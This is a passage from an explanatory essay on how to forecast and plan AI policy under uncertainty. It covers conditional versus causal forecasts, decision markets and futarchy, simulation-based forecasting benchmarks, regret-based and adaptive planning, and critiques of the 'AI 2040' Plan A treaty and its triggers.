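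The correction depends on how accurately she can measure the cause. Suppose she can't tell directly how hard AI is to make safe, but a scientific panel gets it right 80% of the time in both kinds of world. If she makes the same adjustment using the panel's judgment, she gets a risk of 12.2% with limits and 9.3% without. Limits still look harmful because, even among the worlds the panel calls hard, governments adopt limits more often in those that really are hard.

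She should also avoid conditioning on anything the limits change, such as how much computing power developers use. If the limits work by reducing computing power, comparing worlds with equal amounts of it won't show their benefit.

Another approach is to ask about decisions that people make for reasons unrelated to the risk. She could suppose, for example, that a legislature passes the limits and a court then strikes them down over a drafting error. The legislature's vote is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but the drafting error isn't evidence either way. In the illustration, the risk is 14.7% if the court upholds the limits and 29.4% if it strikes them down (0.72 × 40% + 0.28 × 2%). Both figures are high because AI is hard to make safe in 72% of the worlds where the vote succeeds, but their ratio correctly shows that limits halve the risk. This approach fails if judges forgive drafting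 errors more readily when they are frightened of AI.

A lottery avoids that problem. A regulator with too few inspectors could draw lots to decide which companies to audit first. A forecast that depends on the draw would be an effect forecast, because the draw reveals nothing about the companies. But this only works for decisions that a government makes many times. The United States and China won't draw lots to decide on a treaty, and a single draw wouldn't be enough anyway.

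For such a treaty, the forecaster can at least state her causal model: what affects what, and by how much. In hers, the difficulty of making AI safe affects both the choice of limits and the risk, and limits also affect the risk. A critic can then dispute a particular number. For example, a critic who expects limits to push research towards less careful developers might argue that limits would raise the risk in easy worlds from 2% to 5%. Imposing limits would then give a total risk of 9.5% instead of 6.7%, which is still lower than 13.4%. The model can't show who is right about the 5%, but it shows that the disagreement wouldn't change the decision.

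### Can markets reveal the effects of policies?

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests traders think the event is about 30% likely. In a conditional market, traders get their money back unless some other event happens. One market could let people bet on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk, and another on the price if it keeps him. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to guide decisions, and he calls government by this method "futarchy". Voters would choose the goals, and the government would adopt the policies that market prices suggest are most likely to achieve them.

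Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, objects that these markets only produce conditional forecasts. Suppose there is a rumour that the chair of Tesla's board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fires him, traders will think the rumour is more likely to be true and that she may damage the company in other ways. So they will pay less for Tesla's shares in the market where Musk leaves, even if they think his successor would do a slightly better job.

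Letting the markets make the decision would keep private motives out of it, but prices can still favor the worse choice. Dynomight gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. When the markets close, someone flips the coin whose contract costs more, and the holders of the other contract get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If B turns out to be the tails coin before the markets close, its price will collapse and they will get a refund, so they mostly pay for it only when it wins.

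Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%. This was far too high as an estimate of its chance of landing heads. But the market's final decision would be good, because by then everyone would know whether B always lands heads. Choosing B if it does and A otherwise gives an 84% chance of heads (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6).

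In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in these examples are misleading. He argues that the distortion arises only when new information comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides. If the decision follows immediately from the price, it can't depend on anything the traders didn't know. He would therefore announce the moment of decision in advance and let people with inside information trade.

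The sequence can lead to the wrong choice when the time of the decision is uncertain. In another version of the coin example, the market is equally likely to close before or after the truth about coin B comes out. Before it comes out, a contract on B is worth 74 cents, although the coin has a 59% chance of heads. If that chance were only 50%, the contract would still be worth 67 cents, and a market that closed early would lead to choosing B over a coin with a 60% chance. Hanson's remedy is to hold a separate market just before each possible closing time, with "wait" as a third option.

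Hanson also suggests, in *Decision Selection Bias*, that a government using these markets should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted. A reader asked whether people would have to bet specifically on what happens after a random rejection. The illustration about limits suggests that early bettors would. If a lottery cancels 5% of the limits that governments would otherwise adopt, the overall risk in worlds without limits rises only from 8.1% to 8.4%, because most of those worlds never came close to having limits. But the risk after a cancellation by lottery is 29.4%, the same as when the court struck the limits down. If traders bet in the last few minutes, when everyone expects the limits to pass, nearly all the remaining chance of rejection comes from the lottery, so Hanson's simpler version, in which they bet on what happens after a rejection for any reason,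 also works.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that the bias remains even when the market makes the decision. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in Times Square. The statue is a waste of money, but traders may believe that a country builds such things only when its economy is strong. Market approval would then suggest that other traders have good news about the economy. Each trader therefore expects the country to be richer if the bull is built, and their bids based on this expectation get it approved. Conversely, the market could reject a bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis is coming.

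This is the best argument against Hanson because it doesn't rely on a scheming official or a trick coin. But it applies only while traders are unsure what other traders know. Once a public price has settled, traders learn nothing new from an approval that follows automatically from it, so the bias should disappear. Hanson seems to be right about that case, but his critics are right about markets where information is still arriving or officials make up their own minds. Decisions about AI are nearly always of the latter kind, since legislators argue about them for months, read secret reports and react to accidents. Traders would also have to tie up their money for years, and they couldn't collect on a bet that AI would kill everyone.

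Changing the payouts doesn't help on its own. Dynomight proves that if the market always refunds bets when the price is too low, no payout formula can make traders bid what they believe, because they earn nothing for being right about what would have happened in the refunded cases. The proof doesn't rule out fixing this by sometimes taking the unpopular option. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a rule with some randomness can reward honest forecasts even if it usually picks the option that looks best.

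*Replication Markets* (2020) describes how this could work for bets on whether scientific findings will hold up. If researchers repeat each study with a probability of 5%, the market multiplies the payouts by 20 for the studies they repeat. Traders then have as much reason to be accurate as if researchers repeated every study. The method would be riskier for AI policy. In the illustration, a government that dropped its limits 5% of the time would add about 0.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe (5% of the 6.7-point difference).

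If the government instead randomizes only rarely, manipulation becomes cheap. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a market that pays out only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin flip, while officials choose the option the market favors in 80% of the remaining cases. A bad contractor that bids up its own price loses its stake only 0.5% of the time but usually gets the contract, so it could profitably risk nearly 160 times what the contract is worth to it. Even traders with no interest in the decision can have bad incentives. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader can profit by getting the market to pick a worse option.

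There is little evidence from real markets. Ford once ran conditional markets on whether customers would like proposed car features, and prices for the unpopular ones were much too high. Traders may have thought Ford would test a feature only if it had some merit. But Ford never showed customers some of the features and may have cancelled those markets, which could also explain the prices. Manifold's traders later beat one of the site's users 4–3 at rock paper scissors by playing whichever move their conditional market favoured, but someone playing at random would win half such matches.

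Dynomight still wants more conditional markets and thinks people should treat them like observational statistics. That seems right for AI. A market on the probability of catastrophe given a treaty would be useful, but a minister would have to correct for common causes of the treaty and the catastrophe, as with any other conditional forecast.

### Only one history to score against

A forecast of a choice's effect consists of two forecasts, one for each option, and at most one of them can be checked against the outcome. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of catastrophe at 7% if governments impose limits, but without limits, one puts it at 13% and the other at 3%. They disagree about whether limits reduce the risk, yet if governments impose limits, they will get the same score whatever happens.

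Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares policy debates to experiments in which people get to invent the data for the control group. In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think so and liberals didn't. The answers matched political views so closely that the question could have served as an item on an ideology scale. Both sides agreed that Reagan nearly died in the 1981 assassination attempt, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him, which nobody can check.

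Forecasters' accuracy about the branch that happened may be evidence of their accuracy about the one that didn't. Tetlock imagines forecasters who predicted, before 2003, what would happen if the United States did or didn't invade Iraq. He thinks those who foresaw the sectarian fighting might also deserve more trust about what would have happened without an invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that this depends on whether the two questions need the same knowledge. Someone who understands Iraqi politics could be good at both, but predicting whether Washington would invade is a different skill.

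*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) tested how much experts' accuracy depends on which course history takes. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also made forecasts about secession and border changes. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

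Experts on nuclear proliferation did better than the others, with an average squared error of 0.034 against 0.057. Experts on borders and secession had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors on that subject grew about two and a half times as fast with time. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and the first group had only four proliferation experts and the second had 11. The researchers had also picked events that change slowly to give forecasters a chance of being right.

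They then rescored the old forecasts against alternative histories. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the proliferation experts' advantage would have grown from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the weapons had also spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage would have shrunk to 0.36. A nuclear war would have eliminated it, because the experts had given a nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, while the other forecasters had given it 13%. Since no war occurred, the experts' error on the nuclear war questions was 0.01 and the others' was 0.06. Had a war broken out by 2007, the errors would have been 0.85 and 0.73.

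The study's "counterfactual interventions" changed the answers used to score the forecasts but left the forecasts alone. Nobody in the study forecast what an Iranian bomb would lead to, and, as the researchers point out, people who thought an event unlikely will necessarily score worse if it happens. The exercise therefore can't show whether experts are good at judging effects. It does show that one event can reverse a ranking of forecasters, so a good record in a quiet period is weak evidence about who to trust on catastrophes.

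### Rerunning history in a simulation

Researchers can run a simulated history twice, once with a change and once without it. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, therefore used simulations in its FOCUS programme. Intelligence agencies often conclude after a failure that a different method would have prevented it, and they train analysts accordingly. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that researchers had rarely measured how accurate such claims are, so nobody knew whether agencies were learning the right lessons.

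FOCUS set out to develop better methods and test them by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA says the programme helped analysts work out how history would have differed if someone had acted otherwise on a given date. But its summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't identify the methods that worked, so a forecaster can learn little from it beyond the programme's design.

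The most detailed published attempt is *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which used Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers ran 11 games and saved each one at turn 60. They had already played the games to the end, so they could score forecasts at once. Forecasters got a report on the game so far, with tables of each civilization's money, cities and technologies, and predicted the game's state at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270.

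The design allows all three kinds of question about the same game. A plain forecast question might be whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a conditional forecast, the researchers would play many games and count how often two events occur together, but they haven't released this part yet. For an effect forecast, they copy the saved game, change something in the copy and continue playing. They tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold, which is a large gift given that the richest civilization in one game had only 455 at turn 60.

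Lee and colleagues compared nine AI models, all from 2025, on 4,655 yes-or-no questions. The models' average squared errors ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weakest models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. All nine could answer questions about turn 60 almost perfectly, so they had understood the reports and their mistakes came from forecasting.

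Forecasts were mostly less accurate the further ahead they went. The models' average error was 0.205 at 30 turns ahead, peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210 turns. On questions that asked for a number, such as the size of a treasury, error rose almost fivefold between the nearest and furthest dates. Forecasts of money were also too optimistic. In one analysis, the treasury should have fallen below the model's low estimate only 10% of the time, but at the two furthest dates it did so about half the time.

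Lee and colleagues report a positive "gain" for every model on both interventions, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. As they explain in their appendix, the gain compares two forecasts by the same model, one made without knowing about the change and one made after learning of it. Both are scored on what happened in the changed game. A positive gain means that learning of the change moved the model's forecasts in the right direction on average, but they could still be far off. For example, a model that raises its forecast from 20% to 25% for an event that then happens has a gain of 0.08, but its forecast is still poor.

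The researchers also ran a placebo check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to see whether it was just reacting to the word "if". Its error was 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was a real switch to a republic, its error rose to 0.360, much worse than always answering 50%. The content of the condition clearly made a difference, but this is no evidence that the model understood what the switch would change. Opus 4.5 may have overreacted to the switch, or the changed games may have been harder to predict. The researchers don't explain why the model's forecasts got so much worse when the other nine models improved.

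No human standard for comparison exists yet. Ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two games, and their average forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the five possible answers (an error of 0.154, compared with 0.152). They may have found the reports tedious or the game unfamiliar. Their questions also weren't matched to the ones the models answered, and none was about an intervention.

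Running each version of a game only once can't show the effect of a change, even if the copy is perfect, because luck also differs between the two runs. For an outcome that is about 50% likely, the measured difference would have a standard error of seven percentage points with 100 runs of each version, and about two with 1,000. Lee and colleagues suggest, as future work, running each game many times.

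Such a game could directly test whether people make the mistake in the limits illustration. Civilizations that choose to become republics probably differ from the rest, for example because they have already discovered the necessary technology, so their later success is partly due to those earlier differences. Researchers could ask people to predict what happens to civilizations that choose a republic and to those that have one imposed on them, then see who gives different answers for the two groups and whether training helps. The results would be good evidence about a skill that ministers and their advisers need.

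Success at forecasting Freeciv would be much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI policy. Freeciv's rules never change and its computer opponents follow fixed scripts, whereas companies and governments look for ways around a new law. A model may also have read Freeciv's rules during training, including what a republic does, but there is no such rulebook for limits on AI. A forecaster who is excellent at Freeciv might therefore be no better than anyone else at estimating the 20% and 40% in the illustration.

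## Planning for several futures

A minister may never get a reliable estimate of what limits on AI would achieve, but she still has to decide whether to impose them. Comparing plans can help, because one of them may do well enough in every future she takes seriously.

1. List the possible plans, including doing nothing.
2. Run each plan through every scenario and record how well it does.
3. Find the conditions in which it fails.
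4. Repair the plan so that it copes with those conditions, then test it again.
5. Attach triggers, which are indicators with a response agreed in advance.
6. Set dates for reviewing the plan, even if no trigger has fired.

Suppose she is considering whether to make companies keep their AI chips in audited data centres. She could act now, wait, or prepare by registering chips, training inspectors and passing a law that takes effect when a trigger shows that AI is improving quickly. Progress levels off for a decade in the slow future, while superintelligence is only a few years away in the fast one. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

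| Plan | Score if slow | Score if fast | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare, with a trigger | 90 | 60 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. In the slow future, waiting is best with a score of 100 and acting now scores 60, so acting now has a regret of 40. Preparing isn't the best plan in either future, but its regret never exceeds 20. A minister who mainly wants to avoid a serious mistake would therefore prepare.

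She can also compare expected scores. If p is the probability of the fast future, they are:

- acting now: 60(1 − p) + 80p = 60 + 20p
- waiting: 100(1 − p) + 0p = 100 − 100p
- preparing: 90(1 − p) + 60p = 90 − 30p

Preparing has the highest expected score when p is between about 14% and 60%. It beats waiting when 90 − 30p > 100 − 100p, or p > 1/7, and it beats acting now when 90 − 30p > 60 + 20p, or p < 60%.

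Two advisers who put the probability of the fast future at 20% and 55% should both recommend preparing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. More research on the probability would help only if it could move the minister's estimate outside the range where preparing is best. Even then, a wrong choice near the edge of that range lowers the expected score only slightly. If the true probability is 70%, for example, acting now has an expected score of 74 and preparing has 69.

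A drawback of choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret is that adding a plan the minister rejects can change her choice among the others. Suppose an adviser suggests a total ban on AI chips, which would score 0 in the slow future and 120 in the fast one. The ban's largest regret is 100, so she rejects it. But it raises the best score in the fast future from 80 to 120, which raises the largest regret for preparing from 20 to 60. The largest regret for acting now is still 40, so she switches from preparing to acting now. Regret is useful for finding a plan's weak spots, but she should check the expected scores before she decides.

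### Robust decisions and adaptive pathways

A table can compare two futures, but a real decision can depend on dozens of uncertain quantities. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such problems and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst uses a computer model to test a proposed plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. A search algorithm then looks for a simple description of the cases in which the plan fails. The analyst presents those cases to the decision makers as scenarios, and they revise the plan and test it again.

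Lempert and David Groves applied the method to a water agency's long-term plan in southern California. The plan did badly mainly in futures that combined less rain, less water soaking into the ground, and cuts to imported supplies. Lempert and Groves also tested versions in which the agency would monitor its reserves and invest more if they fell too low, and those versions failed less often.

Hydrologists know a lot about how rain becomes groundwater, but nobody has a comparable model of how audits affect the risk from AI. Simulating ten thousand futures with a bad model doesn't make the model better. A minister can still adopt the practice of searching for the conditions in which her preferred plan fails.

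Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues focused on the order of the steps. In their adaptive policy pathways method, published in 2013, planners work out the conditions under which each measure will stop being good enough and which other measures they could still switch to at that point. The resulting diagram looks like a metro map, with some lines ending early and others connecting.

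London's long-term flood plan for the Thames estuary works similarly. The authorities maintain and raise the existing defences first, and keep several later options open, including a new barrier. They tie the larger steps to sea level, so if the sea rises faster than expected, they take the same steps sooner. But a barrier takes decades to plan and build. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year and a new barrier takes 30 years (invented figures), they have to commit to it while the water is still 30 cm below the limit.

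AI policy can use the same idea by tying each step to what AI systems can do rather than to a year. People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive could then agree on a plan. The plan would still need to allow for the time it takes to respond.

### How much weight remote cases deserve

Critics object that planning without probabilities gives unlikely futures too much weight. Suppose an adviser adds a bizarre third future to the original table, in which acting now scores 100 and the other two plans score 0. The largest regret for preparing rises to 100, so acting now, whose largest regret is 40, looks safest. This happens even if the third future has a one-in-a-million chance.

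Robust decision making can avoid this by bringing in probabilities at the end. Suppose the minister thinks the fast future has a 30% chance if the bizarre one doesn't happen. Preparing then has an expected score of 81 and acting now has 66, so preparing is ahead by 15 points. In the bizarre future, preparing is behind by 100. If r is the chance of the bizarre future, preparing is still better if 15(1 − r) is more than 100r, which means r is below 13%. She doesn't need to estimate r if she is confident it is below 13%.

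This is a good answer for outlandish cases, but it doesn't settle much when informed people disagree about whether a case is remote, as they do about superintelligence within a few years. In RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against acting early. If AI advances quickly and governments aren't ready, the harm could be severe, while early spending on testing and expertise would be useful either way. But premature rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals, hold back defensive uses of AI, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was missed. These harms are easy to underrate because they are spread out and arrive late. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

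It recommends investments that are useful in every future, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This is sensible but helps only with the easier decisions. Mandatory audits of every data centre would be expensive in a slow future and valuable in a fast one, so the minister still has to weigh the cost in one against the benefit in the other.

### RAND's advice on using forecasts

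Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials treat AGI forecasts the way defence planners treat contingencies. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter a lot, without first agreeing on how likely it is. A forecast of AGI by 2030 would likewise give officials a future to prepare for, and they could ask how a particular investment or agreement would change that future.

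The review also matches policies to the evidence they should depend on. Security measures should depend on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before it goes on sale. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. Help for displaced workers can depend on actual job losses, but governments need to build the system for delivering it beforehand, since that takes years.

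The review suggests triggers such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials who had assumed a long timeline would then have to reconsider. But Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. A trigger in their sense therefore starts a reassessment, after which officials still have to choose what to do. They can take the circumstances into account, but they might also do nothing.

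Three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, wrote most of the first draft of the RAND review, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts, and reviewed and revised the text. The merit of the advice doesn't depend on who drafted it, and readers can check the sources. Still, the review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, and those organizations include the three companies that made these models.

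### The plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* tests one ambitious policy by describing how it might go. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president has to choose a strategy. The blogger thezvi summarizes the scenario's five options in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
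| B | Sabotages China's AI projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead over China by slowing down alone |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI |

The president chooses Plan A in 2029. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Daniel Kokotajlo says the plan rests on four principles. The two countries buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies publish how they train their models, which helps safety researchers and lets everyone see what values the models have. AI spreads widely, so that no company or government has a monopoly. And if the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres they have built since signing it, to return roughly to where they started.

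AI still improves quickly under the deal. By the mid-2030s it matches top human experts, and the countries stop there while researchers use it to help work out how to make superintelligence safe. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest live on a dividend from the new wealth. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

In his introduction for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that the authors expect the deal to fall apart eventually, which is one reason they don't recommend a longer delay. The New START arms treaty expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. China might also hide about 1.5% of its chips. The authors calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to become dangerous, which gives the open projects time to finish first. But better chips and algorithms will make secret projects easier over time.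 These are the main arguments against Plan S, a shutdown with no end date that would need the deal to last much longer.

The case for Plan A depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If a few months of work were enough, the deal would be unnecessary. If ten years weren't enough, the countries would have to keep extending the pause, which the plan allows but which would give the deal more time to fail. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve the problem in a decade, but might with the help of a billion trustworthy AI researchers. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

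The authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate, and TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) notes that the authors were still revising their supplements in late September, so anyone quoting their figures should say which version they come from. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the president in the scenario has signed anything. If he is right, there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before the deal is signed.

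A planner who takes these odds seriously will want steps that are useful even without a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests several, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting how much computing power companies use for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules.

### Testing policies with detailed stories

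The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals would fail scenario scrutiny. Supporters who tried to write a plausible story in which their proposal succeeds might find that they couldn't, or that the proposal had side effects they hadn't mentioned. The group admits that few people have a reason to do this, because testing their own policy may embarrass them and testing a rival's is a lot of work.

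*Additional research for Plan A* calls for detailed scenarios of competing plans, and for versions of Plan A that change one or more of its assumptions. This would help because readers can't compare a 90-page plan with one described in a single paragraph.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. He also complains that *AI 2040* mixes description, prediction and recommendation, and that its detail makes it seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that coherence was difficult to achieve, because ideas that seemed good often turned out, once written down, to conflict with another part of the plan. It concedes that the plan should ideally have separated predictions from recommendations more clearly, and points to a supplement on the plan's assumptions that tries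 to do so.

Writing the story exposed contradictions, so the exercise had some of its claimed benefits. But a plan can be free of contradictions and still be very unlikely to work, and a writer who wants the plan to succeed can choose helpful events throughout. A good test would be for a critic to write the events and the plan's supporters to respond, as in the role-playing games.

A story can also leave out an obvious alternative. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that in none of the five plans does the American government take over the AI companies. Politicians who compete to look tough on unpopular companies might find a takeover appealing, and the reader doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A minister in another country would need to know whether her plan still works if the American government takes over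 the companies.

### Objections to the deal

Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told the outlet that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion. Friedman objects more precisely, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that Plan A attracts China with the terms Washington is least likely to accept, which are access to American algorithms and time to catch up. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

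In the scenario, China is expected to agree to the deal because it is losing the race and would be better off with a tie. That might explain why China would sign, but the scenario also assumes that America would, and this reason doesn't explain that. Thezvi replies that many agreements looked impossible until there was enough pressure to make them. That is true, but it doesn't help a forecaster distinguish this deal from the many that never happened.

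Krier's main worry is that the plan would give governments tools for repression. Its inspectors look for countries that cheat on the deal, and he thinks it does too little to stop officials from abusing their new powers. The authors answer that the American president can already commandeer AI companies under existing law, and that publishing the companies' research would let everyone see what only insiders can see now. Publication would make some abuses harder to hide. But the plan would add something that legal power doesn't provide, a working system for monitoring every large data centre, and a government could misuse that system after the deal had ended.

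Tom Davidson accepts the case for slowing down but thinks this deal could make a later collapse more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the plan holds back software while the world keeps building chips, so computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make AI's rapid self-improvement about five times faster. If the deal broke down, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

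How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 80% if it collapses. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 60% should sign if the chance of collapse is below about 73%, while someone who thinks it is 10% should sign only if that chance is below about 7%. So two people who agree about the deal's strengths and weaknesses could still disagree about whether to sign it.

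Davidson would start by limiting chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but once they had built the data centres, they would be very reluctant to destroy them. This argument is strong because his approach keeps open an option that Plan A closes. The AI Futures Project has invited someone to write a version of the plan that takes this approach. But it chose to limit software partly because new algorithms are likely to leak to secret projects, while chips are much harder to smuggle. Davidson agrees that leaks are a serious drawback and isn't sure which approach is safer.

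His objection also qualifies a claim by Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, that even a partial version would be useful. Inspections and published research might well be useful on their own, but a version that let the stock of chips keep growing without a believable way to destroy them could be worse than no deal.

### How triggers fail

In the regret table, preparing scores 60 in the fast future only because the trigger works. Suppose the trigger fails half the time, and preparing scores 10 when it does. Preparing then averages 35 in the fast future, and it is the best plan only when the probability of that future is between 22% and 40%, rather than between 14% and 60%. If the trigger fails more than 80% of the time, preparing is never the best plan. The minister may therefore learn more by studying her trigger than by refining her forecast.

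Triggers often fail because they are vague. "AI completes multiweek software projects" could mean that a system once finished a project that would take a person two weeks, or that it reliably finishes most projects of that length. The projects could be tidy exercises or work on a bank's old software, and engineers might have corrected the system along the way. Officials who don't want to act can choose a stricter reading. A usable trigger would specify the set of projects, the success rate, how much help is allowed, who runs the test and how often.

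A clear trigger can still fire too late. Suppose the length of project that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a government needs 18 months to hire inspectors and start work. In 18 months, that length doubles four and a half times, which makes it about 23 times longer. If the government starts hiring when AI can complete a two-week project, AI will be able to complete projects that take a person most of a year by the time the inspectors start work. To have inspectors ready when AI can do a month's work (160 hours), the government would need to start when it can do seven hours' work. These figures are invented, but they show why slow institutions need triggers that seem far too early.

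Vitalik Buterin has proposed triggers that both sides of the AI debate could accept in advance, such as unemployment above 25% or an AI-enabled pandemic. If enough of them happened within a set period, people who now oppose a slowdown would become more open to one. People who expect none of them to happen would lose little by agreeing. The triggers would show who had been right, but some would probably come late. Kokotajlo says AI companies are automating their own research before most other jobs, so a dangerous system could exist while unemployment is still low.

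thezvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have rushed past many earlier red lines "almost without a second thought." It costs nothing to promise a response to a distant event. When the event arrives, the response has a price, and the people who have to pay it are usually the ones who decide whether it still applies.

Plan A's main safeguard has this problem in an extreme form. Most American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and most Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. If one country secretly raced ahead, the other would destroy the cheat's data centres and expect to lose its own. Davidson notes that the fear of retaliation, which stops each side from striking under nuclear deterrence, would here discourage a country from punishing a cheat. If America cheated, China would have to choose between losing its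 data centres and letting the race go on. It would also need to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. China's remaining computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. If the president hesitated for a few days, the strike might come too late.

Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but an error could destroy much of the world's economy. People would also have to trust AI with this decision during the years when the plan assumes they are still learning whether they can.

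Anthropic is one company that has dropped a trigger. In 2023 it pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. It removed that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone.

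These are serious reasons, and adaptive planning involves changing a plan after learning something. But Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023. If it wasn't willing to pause while they carried on, it could have said so then. The pledge would have sounded weaker, but other people could have planned around it. The trouble with thresholds was harder to foresee, and the company might have responded better by deciding in advance what it would do when a test was inconclusive.

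Anthropic later delayed its next flagship model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to. Outsiders couldn't have predicted that delay from the policy, so a government can't rely on similar restraint when it makes plans.

A planner can make a trigger harder to abandon by letting someone else, such as a regulator with access to the company's tests, decide whether it has fired. She can also start with less disruptive responses, like more frequent inspections, and save more disruptive ones for stronger evidence. If a pause makes sense only when rivals pause too, the rule should include that condition from the beginning. Changes to the rule could take effect only after a delay of, say, six months, so that nobody can rewrite it as soon as it becomes burdensome.

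## Assessing AI risk when it depends on choices

A forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe is combining a view of the technology, such as how hard it is to make AI safe, with a prediction of what people will do about it, including whether governments will set triggers and keep to them. Carlsmith's six premises also combine the two, since one is about people's incentives to build dangerous systems.

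In the invented example about limits on AI, the overall risk of catastrophe is 9.7%. It would be 6.7% if governments imposed limits in every world and 13.4% if they never did. Governments adopt limits in a quarter of the worlds, so a simple weighted average would give 11.7%. The overall risk is lower than that because governments adopt limits more often where AI is hard to make safe, which is where limits prevent the most catastrophes.

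If every government adopted limits tomorrow for some unrelated reason, the overall risk would fall to 6.7%, although nobody would have learned anything about AI. So when a forecaster changes her published figure, readers can't tell whether she has changed her mind about AI or about what governments will do.

### Two forecasters with the same figure

Anna believes the figures in that example. Her colleague Ben agrees that AI has a 30% chance of being hard to make safe, but he thinks limits achieve nothing because developers will move to countries that don't have them. He puts the risk at 30% in hard worlds and 1% in easy ones, with or without limits. His overall estimate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 1% = 9.7%, the same as Anna's.

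| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 9.7% | 9.7% |
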